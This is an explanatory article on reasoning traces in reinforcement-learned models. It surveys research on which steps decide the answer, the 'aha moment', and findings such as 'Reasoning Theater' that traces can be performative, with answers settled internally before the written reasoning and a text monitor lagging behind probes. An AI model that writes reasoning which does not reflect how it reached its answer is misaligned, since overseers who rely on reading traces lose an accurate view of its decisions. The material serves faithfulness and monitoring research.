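# Decisive steps and mid-trace revisions in reinforcement-learned reasoning models

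## How reasoning traces are produced and what makes a step decisive

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. OpenAI's o1 models brought the approach to public attention in 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model of the same kind, DeepSeek-R1, with an account of how it was trained. Traces can be long; the mathematics examples that DeepSeek collected to train later models average about 6,100 tokens (a token is a piece of text about the size of a short word). In a trace the model plans, calculates and checks, and it sometimes drops an approach and starts again. A revision is a point where the model reopens or abandons an earlier step, plan or answer, whether or not the answer changes afterwards.

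A trace may or may not record how the model solved a problem, though it reads as if it does. This matters in practice because developers inspect traces for signs that a model is misbehaving, and a step with no influence on the answer is poor evidence of how the model reached it.

### One token at a time

To write a trace, the model takes all the text so far, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one token, appends it and repeats. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, describe this as a decision process whose state is the question followed by everything the model has written so far. The model can only add text, so when it writes "wait, that's wrong", the wrong line stays in the trace and every later token depends on both.

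Each token is drawn at random, so the same question gives different traces and often different answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports results for a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. Single samples were right 71.0% of the time on average, while a majority vote over 64 samples was right 86.7% of the time. Voting could help only because the samples gave different answers. A model therefore has a distribution over answers to a question, which researchers estimate from many rollouts, or complete sampled continuations that each end in a final answer.

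Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split the probability of an answer into two parts. In slightly simplified notation, with q for the question, S for a trace and a for the answer:

P(a | q) = sum over all traces S of P(a | S, q) × P(S | q)

The first factor is the probability of answer a given both the trace and the question, and the second is the probability of generating that trace. If a model can get the answer directly from the question, the first factor may hardly vary between traces. Asked for 5 + 4, a capable model will probably answer 9 whatever its trace contains. But a model that can't multiply two six-digit numbers in one pass has to use intermediate results from the trace. Most questions fall between these cases, and a model may use three lines of a trace and ignore the other forty. Because the generation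 process allows all of these possibilities, we can only determine which lines matter through experiments.

### Training on outcomes and training by imitation

Outcome-based training is reinforcement learning that rewards only the correctness of the final answer. It also goes by the name reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), because a program can check the answer. DeepSeek used a version called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which works like this:

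1. Sample a group of traces for one question. In a run on a 32-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek drew 16 per question.
2. Compare each final answer with the reference answer and score it 1 or 0.
3. Subtract the group's average score from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the trace's "advantage".
4. Adjust the model so that traces with a positive advantage become more probable and traces with a negative one less so.

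Suppose 4 of the 16 traces end in the right answer. The average reward is 0.25, each correct trace gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes no training signal.

Liu and colleagues explain that in this scheme every token of a trace receives the same advantage, so the step that solved the problem gets the same credit as an irrelevant detour earlier in the trace. DeepSeek also tried rewarding individual steps but gave up, partly because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. It kept a small reward for putting the working between the right markers, regardless of what the working contains.

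DeepSeek-R1-Zero came from applying this training directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model that had so far learned mainly to continue text. DeepSeek-R1 was trained in four stages: fine-tuning on several thousand curated traces, reinforcement learning, more fine-tuning, and a second round of reinforcement learning. Human annotators and another model had rewritten the curated traces in a conversational first person. According to an appendix to the *DeepSeek-R1* report, the vivid style mainly reflects these engineering choices and may lead users to place unwarranted trust in the model.

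DeepSeek also made reasoning models by distillation, without a reinforcement-learning stage. It trained six smaller Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, to reproduce about 800,000 samples, including about 600,000 reasoning traces that it had filtered for correct answers. The distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6% on the AIME, compared with 47.0% for a model that DeepSeek trained from the same base by reinforcement learning. Distilled models are open and small enough for a university group to run, so a good deal of the research on traces uses them. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025), for example, uses distilled models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters as its "aha models".

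A distilled model is trained to match its teacher's text, including the word "wait", and no reward tests whether pausing helps the student. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tracked "wait" through the training histories of open models. In 18 runs of reinforcement learning on base models that lacked the word, accuracy on MATH-500, a standard mathematics benchmark, rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" stayed below 0.05 occurrences per 1,000 tokens in 17 of the runs. Other openers such as "hmm" or "let me check" did not replace it. Imitation did introduce the word. Its frequency rose from under 0.01 to 3.25 per 1,000 tokens in the distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 13 of 14 models that started from a base without the word picked it up when fine-tuned on traces.

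So a "wait" in a distilled model is mainly evidence about its training text. But reinforcement learning can also change how often a model uses such words. Kou and colleagues found that one released recipe for the open model OLMo-3, whose base model already used "wait", raised the word's rate from about 5 to 12.7 per 1,000 tokens. A model called "RL-trained" has also usually been trained by imitation first, since fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning has become the dominant recipe, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026).

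### The "aha moment"

Much of the argument about revisions goes back to one trace in DeepSeek's report. An intermediate version of DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trying to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squared both sides twice to get a fourth-degree equation, then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started over.

DeepSeek presented this as a model learning to spend more thought on a problem by re-evaluating its first approach. The researchers wrote that it was an aha moment for them too, because the right incentives had been enough for the model to do this without being taught. The printed excerpt shows that the model wrote a revision, but not whether the revision changed anything. The algebra shown before the interruption is correct, the restart begins with the same squaring as the first attempt, and the excerpt ends before any answer.

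Where revisions come from is a separate question from whether they help. DeepSeek found that reflective words became five to seven times as frequent over training, with "wait" almost absent early on and spiking after step 8,000. But when Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 mathematics problems, it produced "Aha" and "wait" even without reinforcement learning. Both findings can be true if training amplified behavior already present in small amounts. The increase also need not be sudden. *Logic-RL* (2025) reports a separate reinforcement-learning run in which the frequency of reflective words rose steadily and the model never wrote the famous phrase "aha moment".

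Liu and colleagues found that self-reflection in DeepSeek-R1-Zero did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) count a mid-trace change of strategy as an "aha" only if traces containing it do better. That seems right, because people care about whether the revision affected the answer. Words like "wait" are easy to count, but testing for an effect requires defining what counts as one.

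### Decisive steps

A step in a trace is decisive, or load-bearing, if removing or replacing it would change the distribution of final answers. This definition is counterfactual because it compares the trace the model wrote with one it didn't write. It doesn't specify what happens to the text around the step or the text after it, and different choices give different results for the same step.

Yu and colleagues use the sum 99² + 99 + 1 as an example. Suppose a model writes this trace for it:

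1. 99² = 9,801.
2. 9,801 + 99 = 9,900.
3. 9,900 + 1 = 9,901.
4. Wait, let me check. 99² + 99 = 99 × 100 = 9,900, and one more is 9,901.

A step is necessary if the answer depends on it when the surrounding steps are intact, and sufficient if it can produce the right answer even after errors are put into those steps. Step 4 is hardly necessary, since the first three lines have already reached 9,901. But it may well be sufficient, because it contains a complete derivation of its own.

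Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, score a step by how much altering it changes the probability of the model's original answer. They add small random offsets to the step's numbers, cut the trace off right after it, append "The final result is", and measure the probability of the original answer. An answer that a model gives when cut off like this is a forced answer. They measure the change once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps altered too. The score is the average size of the two changes, ignoring signs.

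To use invented numbers, altering step 4 might lower the probability of 9,901 from 0.99 to 0.97 when the earlier lines are intact, and from 0.80 to 0.05 when they are not. The two effects are then 0.02 and 0.75, and the score is 0.385. Judged by necessity alone, the check would have seemed idle. Zhao and colleagues call steps that move the answer "true-thinking" steps and those with minimal effect "decorative". In their counts, a step is decorative if it scores 0.005 or less.

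We can measure the effect of changing step 1 to 99² = 9,811 in two ways. The first is to delete everything after it and let the model write the rest again. The model will probably go on to 9,910 and then 9,911, and the final answer will change unless a later check catches the error. This is the step's *total effect*, which includes its influence through the steps it leads to. The second is to keep lines 2 to 4 exactly as they were. The wrong square is then followed by a line that still contains 9,801 and two statements that the result is 9,901, and the model will almost certainly answer 9,901. The influence that remains when the later steps are held fixed is the *direct effect*, which is close to zero here.

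The same edit to a reasoning step can look decisive or irrelevant depending on how its effect is measured, and both measurements are valid. Editing early steps while leaving later ones unchanged will tend to show little effect, because the later steps already contain the early steps' results.

Published measures don't always fit one side of this distinction. Yu and colleagues define necessity by regenerating the later steps after the change, which is close to measuring a total effect. But they also require the new continuation to differ in meaning from the old one, which prevents the model from rediscovering the missing idea, as it often might otherwise. Zhao and colleagues remove the later steps and force an answer. A sentence like "let's try factoring first" could influence every later step and still barely change an answer forced at that point, because it doesn't yet contain a result.

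Researchers also commonly measure how far a distribution of answers has moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between old and new probabilities, weighted by the old ones. If the answers 9,901 and 9,911 have probabilities of 90% and 10% with the original step and 50% each with its replacement, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Identical distributions give zero. The order matters (swapping the two distributions here gives 0.51), and the divergence doesn't show whether the answers got better or worse. DeepSeek's version of GRPO also uses KL divergence, as a penalty on drifting too far from a reference model.

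With these definitions, the dispute over the "aha moment" becomes two questions that experiments can address: which steps of a trace decide the answer, and whether training that rewards only the final answer makes the written steps more or less decisive.

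## Finding the point at which the answer is settled

One way to look for decisive steps is to find when the answer stops changing. If a model would give the same answer after the tenth sentence of a trace as after the two-hundredth, the decisive step probably came early, and the other 190 sentences may not have affected the answer. Researchers test for this by collecting forced answers at many points along a trace and by using probes, small classifiers that predict the final answer from the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally for each token).

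### Cutting the trace and forcing an answer

The method works through a finished trace from the front:

1. Let the model answer the question normally, and keep both the trace and the final answer.
2. Cut the trace before its first sentence, add the marker that ends the model's reasoning and the opening words of an answer, and record what the model answers.
3. Do the same with the cut after the first sentence, after the second, and so on to the end.
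4. Over many questions, plot how often the forced answer matches the eventual one at each point.

If the curve is high from the start, the model could usually have given its answer without the trace, whereas a slow climb means the answer depends on something in the trace. Because the comparison is with the model's own final answer, wrong answers also have a point at which they are settled.

The method goes back to Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), who called it early answering in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They tested a 175-billion-parameter chat assistant that predated reasoning models and whose reasoning averaged only four sentences. On three sets of school science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it did so more than 60% of the time. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese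 civil-service exam, the reasoning changed the answer more often than on any other task except AQuA, but accuracy rose by only about one point.

A four-sentence chain gives five forced answers, while a modern trace can give hundreds, and they switch back and forth. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, ran the method on Qwen3, a family of open reasoning models. On multiple-choice and numeric questions, they found about three "transient flips" per trace, where the forced answer switched and then switched back within a few sentences. They filter these out by accepting a new answer only once it has held for several sentences in a row. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the answer changed at some point in 32% of queries. That average includes a task of choosing the right software tool, where the answer almost never changed. On the multiple-choice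 questions, it changed in about half of the traces.

Researchers also disagree about what "settled" means. *Drop the Act* (2026) counts every step as performative once a forced answer has been correct. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, treats the answer as settled at a cut only if the forced answer is correct there and at every later cut. If the right answer is 40 and the forced answers are 12, 40, 12, 12, 40, 40, 40, the model settles at the second cut under the looser rule and at the fifth under the stricter one.

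### Probes, forced answers and a reader of the text

The best-known result on early answers comes from *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The paper mainly studies two reasoning models, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up set of mostly recall-based exam questions in 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Each question has four options, so a probe can be trained to pick one.

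Their first probe looked at the activations of a single token and did barely better than guessing, with 32% accuracy for R1 on MMLU-Redux. The answer apparently isn't available at every token. They then used an attention probe, which looks at all the tokens so far and learns which to weight most. They trained it on beginnings of traces, cut at random lengths and labelled with the option the model eventually chose. Averaged over all positions in the trace, it was right 88% of the time. An identical probe trained on random labels reached only 28%, so the probe's flexibility alone doesn't explain its accuracy. This control doesn't quite rule out the possibility that the probe combines facts the model has represented but not yet combined itself.

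Boppana and colleagues compared the probe with forced answers and with a monitor, another language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) that was given only the text. The monitor had to name the option the model was going to choose, or reply "N/A" if the trace gave no clear sign. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning of the trace, and the monitor reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and their accuracy rose together.

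To put a number on this, the researchers divided the traces into stretches of 5%, measured how fast each method's accuracy was rising in each stretch, and averaged the difference. To use invented numbers, if the probe goes from 85% to 95% over a trace while the monitor goes from 35% to 95%, the slopes are 0.10 and 0.60 and the measure is 0.50. Boppana and colleagues obtained these values:

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
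|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

These values are differences in slope, not accuracy, so a probe that stayed exactly 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout would score zero. R1's 0.012 means that the probe and the monitor improved at about the same rate on the hard questions, though the probe was still somewhat ahead. The contrast between easy and hard questions is much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose value on GPQA-Diamond is about half its value on MMLU-Redux. But its probe performed poorly on GPQA-Diamond, averaging only 51% accuracy. The researchers had trained it on the easier questions and did not retrain it for the harder ones.

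The monitor's instructions also probably lower its early accuracy. They state that "N/A" is better than guessing too early, and that a model discussing an option doesn't necessarily favor it. These rules are sensible, but they mean that part of the gap on MMLU-Redux may reflect the monitor's caution rather than anything missing from the text.

In one example from Boppana and colleagues, R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe gave option B a probability of more than 90% from the first step. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times while the probe's prediction stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning, because the trace reads like a search for an answer that the activations already contain.

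They also ran the comparison on distilled versions of R1 with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, using only MMLU-Redux because GPQA-Diamond was too hard for the small models. Probes could read the answer earlier in larger models. Average probe accuracy rose from 55% for the smallest model to 73% for the 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 88% for the full R1. A larger model presumably stores more of the facts needed for these questions, which leaves less to work out.

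I would put less weight on the size trend than on the difference between easy and hard questions.

The small models learned by imitation and the full R1 by reinforcement learning, so comparing them can't separate the effect of size from that of training method. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, probes on many layers failed to learn anything, possibly because their training was unstable.

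### Harder questions and other models

Later studies in 2026 agree that answers often settle well before the trace ends, but differ on what determines when. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced three open reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Google's gemma-4-26B) to answer after every sentence of their traces, on tasks that included GPQA-Diamond, logic puzzles and the 2025 AIME. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence at which confidence in the forced answer jumps most. Every trace has a largest jump, so finding one proves little. But in gpt-oss-20b the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the size of the second largest, so the answer tended to settle in one sentence rather than gradually.

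The boundary came after 13–23% of the tokens in the gemma model and 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the benchmark. Scalena and colleagues conclude that model family matters more than difficulty. This seems to contradict Boppana and colleagues, but the two groups analyzed different sets of questions. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace where the model was already right without reasoning, and these are the cases that make reasoning on MMLU-Redux look performative. Difficulty may well matter less among the questions that remain.

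Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about model families. They studied nine models, three of them distilled from R1, on seven benchmarks. At each step they checked whether the model's internal layers already favored the correct answer and whether that answer had appeared in the text yet. The two checks gave the same result on 61.9% of steps on average. Agreement varied by benchmark, from 91% for one model on simple logic problems to 4% for another on a planning task. They found no significant difference in agreement among four models from different families.

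A task that is easy for people can still be hard for a model. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which are not reasoning models, on grade-school arithmetic problems. Given only the early steps of a correct solution, the models reached about a twentieth of the accuracy they had with the whole solution. These models can't do the sums without writing them down, so the answer can't be settled early.

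Outside exam questions, results differ on how early the answer is settled. When *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) made a forecasting model predict real events without reasoning, it gave its usual answer 67% of the time. Reasoning mostly made it more confident in its leading candidate. By contrast, *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a model that decides whether to act or abstain, and found almost no information beyond what was in the input text until three-quarters of the way through the reasoning. The probe scored between 0.64 and 0.68 up to that point and 0.976 at the end, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

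### Does an early answer make the later text idle?

An early answer shows that the model could have stopped there, but the text it wrote afterward could still have affected the answer. *Drop the Act* distinguishes temporal faithfulness (whether the model keeps writing after its answer is recoverable) from causal faithfulness (whether the written steps caused the answer). Forced answers measure temporal faithfulness, but people often use them to draw conclusions about causal faithfulness.

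Some experiments support the stronger conclusion. Li and colleagues replaced the text of steps that came after the internal answer had stabilized, and accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points. Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary and forced an answer there, the model still gave its original answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary.

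That comparison is slightly biased against the later text, because in the second case the model still had the whole earlier part intact. When the researchers changed half of the later numbers, 28% of the answers changed, which is a lot if the later text has no effect. However, the later text often restates the answer, and *The Last Word Often Wins* found that a model given a finished chain tends to read off the stated answer instead of following the steps. Some of those changes could therefore come from the model copying an altered number.

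*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that, before any reasoning, a direction in the activations predicted the final answer. Pushing the activations along that direction made models change their answers, so the early signal has some causal effect. But the push also changed the reasoning that followed, sometimes producing an argument from false premises, so it may have changed the answer by changing the reasoning text. An early answer also doesn't mean that the model has planned its reasoning. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that hidden states generally carry little information about the reasoning to come.

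A probe can also detect a leaning that the model later abandons. Boppana and colleagues found their R1 probes well calibrated, so a reading of 90% should be wrong about one time in ten. On a question about Python syntax, the probe reached 90% for one option, but R1 switched once its reasoning identified the question as being about Python 3. The team also found that backtracking and similar turns were more common in traces where the probe's confidence was lower. Scalena and colleagues likewise found many traces in which the model gave a confident forced answer partway through and later dropped it.

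The probe may instead be detecting which candidate the model is about to mention. A model about to write "option C" must represent C in some form, even if it ends up choosing another option. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with puzzles that have several named candidates. They trained separate probes to predict the next candidate the model would mention and its final answer, and applied both just before the model named a wrong candidate. In Qwen3.5-4B, writing ordinary step-by-step text with its reasoning mode off, the probes predicted the next mention correctly 97% of the time and the final answer 22% of the time, where chance was 19%.

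This doesn't explain away the MMLU results. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, using MMLU questions and the kind of probe Boppana and colleagues had used, the final answer was much easier to read than the next mention. The final answer was readable even before the trace mentioned any option letter. The model, task and probe all differed between the two experiments, so nobody yet knows which of them reversed the result.

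Forced answers have the opposite weakness, since they can miss an answer the model is able to give. Dalton gave addition problems to Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model whose last training stage was reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. On 100 problems with two- or four-digit numbers, the final model was right 98% of the time with no reasoning and 95% of the time with its complete reasoning. When Dalton cut the reasoning off two-thirds of the way through and forced an answer, it was right only 17% of the time. A model interrupted halfway through a column-by-column sum probably tends to give a partial result, because that is what the text has led up to. Boppana and colleagues saw a milder version in their 14- and 32-billion-parameter distilled models, where forced answers got worse in the second half of the trace.

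Dalton's data also show, though only in a small sample, that written reasoning can override a correct answer that was available from the start. On ten problems, a checkpoint from before the reinforcement-learning stage had written reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, although both it and the final model answered correctly with no reasoning. When Dalton gave each of them the faulty reasoning, the earlier checkpoint gave the wrong answer on all ten problems and the final model on seven.

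A less artificial test is to cut the trace and let the model continue freely. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) did this on problems with several valid solutions and measured how often the continuations reached the same solution as the original trace. Depending on the model and the version of the task, the typical trace first reached 90% agreement between 40% and 80% of the way through. This is later than the MMLU results would suggest, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Agreement also rose by 11 to 44 points when the model first tried a concrete assignment.

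### Early steps that forced answers miss

Even where forced answers are accurate, scoring sentences by how much they change the forced answer credits the wrong ones. Suppose a model has to count the ways to seat eight people so that two particular people are not next to each other. Early on it writes, "Count the seatings where they do sit together, and subtract." That sentence contains no result, so it barely changes the forced answer and scores close to zero. Many lines later the model does the subtraction and the forced answer becomes correct, so the subtraction gets the credit. But the model only subtracted because of the earlier plan, and without it might have tried to count the cases one by one and lost track.

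Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) point out more generally in *Thought Anchors* that if the model reliably writes a necessary sentence late in the trace, forced answers will be poor at every point before it and can't show which earlier sentences mattered. They forced 100 answers at each sentence in traces from a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 on ten hard mathematics problems. By this measure, calculations had the largest effect. When they let the model write the rest of the trace again from each point, plans and expressions of doubt, including backtracking, had larger effects than calculations.

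## Measuring a sentence's effect by resampling and by attention

The distilled model in *Thought Anchors* is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and the ten problems come from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics questions. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one trace that ended in the right answer and one that didn't. The 20 traces average 144 sentences, and the team generated 100 rollouts from every sentence, or about 288,000 in total.

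GPT-4o labelled each sentence by its function. Calculations made up 33% of the sentences, recalled facts 20%, plans 16% and "uncertainty management" 14%. The last category includes both backtracking, such as "Wait, I made a mistake earlier", and remarks like "Hmm, let's see."

### Counterfactual importance

Counterfactual importance compares the answers a model gives when a sentence is in the trace with the answers it gives when it has written something else there. For one sentence, the procedure is:

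1. Keep the sentence, cut the trace right after it, generate 100 rollouts and record their final answers.
2. Cut the trace just before the sentence and generate another 100 rollouts. The model now writes a new sentence at that position, and then everything that follows.
3. Discard the rollouts whose new sentence means much the same as the original. A small language model turns each sentence into a vector, and the cosine similarity of two vectors (1 if they point the same way) serves as a measure of how close the sentences are in meaning. Only rollouts with a similarity below 0.8 stay in.
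4. Compare the answers in the remaining rollouts with the answers from step 1.

The first step needs no extra rollouts, because the ones that start after a sentence are also the ones that start before the next sentence. Written as a formula, with S for the original sentence and T for the new one:

importance(S) = KL[ P(answer | T in place of S, T differs from S) ‖ P(answer | S kept) ]

The divergence takes its weights from the distribution on the left, so the answers given without the sentence determine how much each difference counts.

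Suppose a model gives only two answers to a question, 19 and 20. With the sentence in place, 80 of 100 rollouts end in 19. When the model rewrites the sentence, 40 of the 100 rollouts begin with a paraphrase of it, and 32 of those end in 19, the same 80%. The other 60 begin with something different, and only 24 of them (40%) end in 19. The importance is then

0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) ≈ 0.38

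If we skip step 3 and use all 100 rollouts, 56% end in 19 and the divergence falls to about 0.15. Bogdan and colleagues call this unfiltered measure resampling importance. It is lower because 40 of the rollouts replace the sentence with a paraphrase that keeps its meaning.

### Why plans score higher than calculations

Suppose we cut a trace just before the line "6 × 65,536 = 393,216". If we force the model to answer immediately, the line appears to matter, as the subtraction did in the seating problem. But the preceding lines have already set up the multiplication, so if we let the model continue, it will almost certainly write the same product, and removing the line will have almost no effect.

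Plans are less constrained than calculations because a model could try several approaches at the same point in a problem, some of which lead to the wrong answer. The rollouts fit this explanation. When the model rewrote a plan or an expression of doubt, the new sentence differed in meaning from the original more often than when it rewrote a calculation. It usually replaced a calculation with another calculation, but replaced plans with many kinds of sentence.

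Counterfactual importance identifies the points where the trace could have gone another way and ended differently, which are not necessarily the sentences the answer depends on. A calculation can therefore be necessary for the answer and still score close to zero.

A sentence's position probably accounts for part of the ranking of categories, because a sentence near the end has less text after it to influence. Restatements of the problem come early and score fairly high, self-checks come mostly in the second half and score lower, and statements of the final answer come last and score lowest. The "uncertainty management" category also combines remarks like "Hmm, let's see" with real backtracking, so its average doesn't measure how much backtracking matters by itself.

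The team repeated the experiment on the same questions with another distilled model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Sentences that stated plans or expressed uncertainty again scored higher than sentences that contained calculations or recalled facts.

### Effects of one sentence on another

The same rollouts show how a sentence affects the rest of the trace. Bogdan and colleagues define the importance of sentence i for a later sentence j as a difference between two probabilities:

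importance(i → j) = P(j appears | i kept) − P(j appears | i rewritten)

Sentence j counts as appearing if the rollout contains any sentence with a similarity of at least 0.8 to it.

In one trace, the model was asked how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. It counted 187 fours and 98 eights, for a difference of 89. The right answer is 90, because the model counted only 48 of the 49 fours in the units place. Stating the difference raised the probability of the sentence "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" by 0.24. That sentence in turn raised the probability of five later checks by between 0.25 and 0.32 each. In one of those checks, the model returned to the fours in the hundreds place, which it had already counted correctly. This check raised the probability of the trace's final answer by 0.41. In this trace, the doubt had a large measurable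 effect on the text that followed, but none of the checks corrected the error and the final answer was wrong.

### Receiver heads and attention suppression

Resampling treats the model as a black box. Bogdan and colleagues also examined the model's attention heads, which let it use earlier text when computing the next token. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has 1,920 heads, each of which distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens so far.

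For each head, the team averaged the attention weights over whole sentences. They then calculated how much attention each sentence receives from later ones, ignoring the four sentences right after it, which would otherwise dominate. The kurtosis of these values is high when the head's attention is concentrated on a few sentences. If one sentence in a hundred gets all the attention, the kurtosis is about 98, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. Heads with high kurtosis are called "receiver heads", and a sentence's receiver-head score is the average attention it gets from the 16 heads with the highest kurtosis (64 in the Llama model).

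Plans, expressions of doubt and self-checks received more of this attention in both models than recalled facts and calculations did. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applied the method to the 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model and also found that many of the top sentences were plans or self-reflection.

Bogdan and colleagues switched heads off and measured accuracy on 32 problems, because attention alone doesn't prove that a head matters. The intact model solved 64%. It solved 49% with 256 receiver heads off and 53% with 256 other heads from the same layers off. With 512 heads off, it solved 28% and 37%, respectively. The second gap is statistically significant, but 512 is more than a quarter of the model's heads, so this is fairly weak evidence that receiver heads have a special role. It is also unclear whether training on reasoning traces creates receiver heads. In the distilled Qwen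 model, these heads gave the most-attended sentences up to 1.8 times as much attention as in its base model, but the Llama model showed no such difference.

Attention suppression tests the link between two sentences. The team kept the text of the trace fixed, blocked every head from attending to one sentence, and passed the trace through the model again. They then compared the model's predictions at each later token with its normal ones. If the predictions in sentence 43 change a lot when sentence 12 is hidden, sentence 43 depends directly on sentence 12. However, models aren't trained on traces with hidden sentences, so some of the change may be a reaction to unfamiliar input.

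### How far the three methods agree

A sentence's receiver-head score correlates at 0.22 with its average effect on later sentences, as measured by resampling, and at 0.19 with attention suppression. The correlation with resampling was positive in 18 of the 20 traces. Suppression and resampling correlate at about 0.2 across pairs of sentences, and at 0.34 for nearby sentences. A correlation of 0.2 means that one measure accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other, and 0.34 for about 12%.

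We should expect some of this disagreement. Suppression holds the later text fixed, so it measures something close to a direct effect, whereas resampling measures a total effect. Over a long distance, most influence passes through the sentences in between, and suppression misses this indirect influence. Neighboring sentences have little text between them, which fits the higher correlation. Sampling noise also lowers all of these figures.

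The correlations between the three methods support the modest conclusion that they pick up some common signal, though Bogdan and colleagues describe the shared structure as surprising. The correlations don't validate receiver-head scores as a low-compute way to find the decisive sentence in a given trace. The methods agree more strongly about categories of sentences, since both resampling and receiver-head attention rank plans and expressions of doubt above calculations. They still disagree about self-checks, which attract a lot of attention from later sentences but have little effect on the answer when the model rewrites them.

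### A worked case: 66666 in hexadecimal

One of the ten problems is to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, which gives 5 × 4 = 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero isn't counted.

The trace reaches the answer 20 in sentence 8. Sentence 9 is a question about whether the four-digit rule always holds, after which the trace affirms the rule and repeats the answer. Sentence 12 contains a better doubt, about whether a leading zero might affect the count. Sentence 13 introduces a plan to convert the number to decimal and work out the binary digits from there.

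The share of rollouts ending in the right answer falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumps at sentence 13. So the new plan in sentence 13 helped. Neither earlier expression of doubt improved the model's chances by itself, even though sentence 12 had named the actual source of the error. Bogdan and colleagues print five alternatives that the model wrote in place of sentence 13, all following the same expression of doubt. Two, which start converting the number to decimal or "step by step", led to the right answer. The other three, including one that starts by writing the first digit as 0110, led to a wrong one.

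Forcing the model to answer right after sentence 13 does not reveal this change of direction. The only result in the trace at that point is still 20, so the model answers incorrectly.

Following its new plan, the model converts the number to 419,430 in decimal. Because this lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, the model concludes in sentence 41 that the number has 19 binary digits. It then identifies the conflict with its earlier count of 20, rechecks the conversion, and in sentence 66 suggests leading zeros as the explanation. Receiver heads attend to sentences that open these stretches of work, such as the start of the conversion and the first mention of the conflict. Attention suppression links the doubt in sentence 12 to the conflict in sentence 43 and the explanation in sentence 66, and links the decimal result to the two places where the model rechecks it. The team's examples of sentences with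 high receiver-head attention do not include sentence 13, which has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace.

The answer also remained unsettled for longer than it appears from the text. After the explanation of the conflict, 20 reappeared in the trace, followed by a question about which number was correct. Rollouts were not all correct until after sentence 73, more than 30 sentences after 19 first appeared in the trace.

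### Reliable problems and small samples

If a model reliably multiplies large numbers by writing out the steps, it will reach the right answer wherever its trace is cut and resampled. Every line then scores zero, even though the model couldn't have answered without writing out the steps. Bogdan and colleagues avoid this by choosing problems the model solves about half the time, so we can infer little from their results about problems it solves routinely.

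Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, openly accept this limitation and propose a simpler measure. A step's "advantage", a term they borrow from reinforcement learning, is the probability of reaching a given answer after the step minus the probability just before it. For the given answer, they mostly use the trace's own final answer, whether it is right or wrong.

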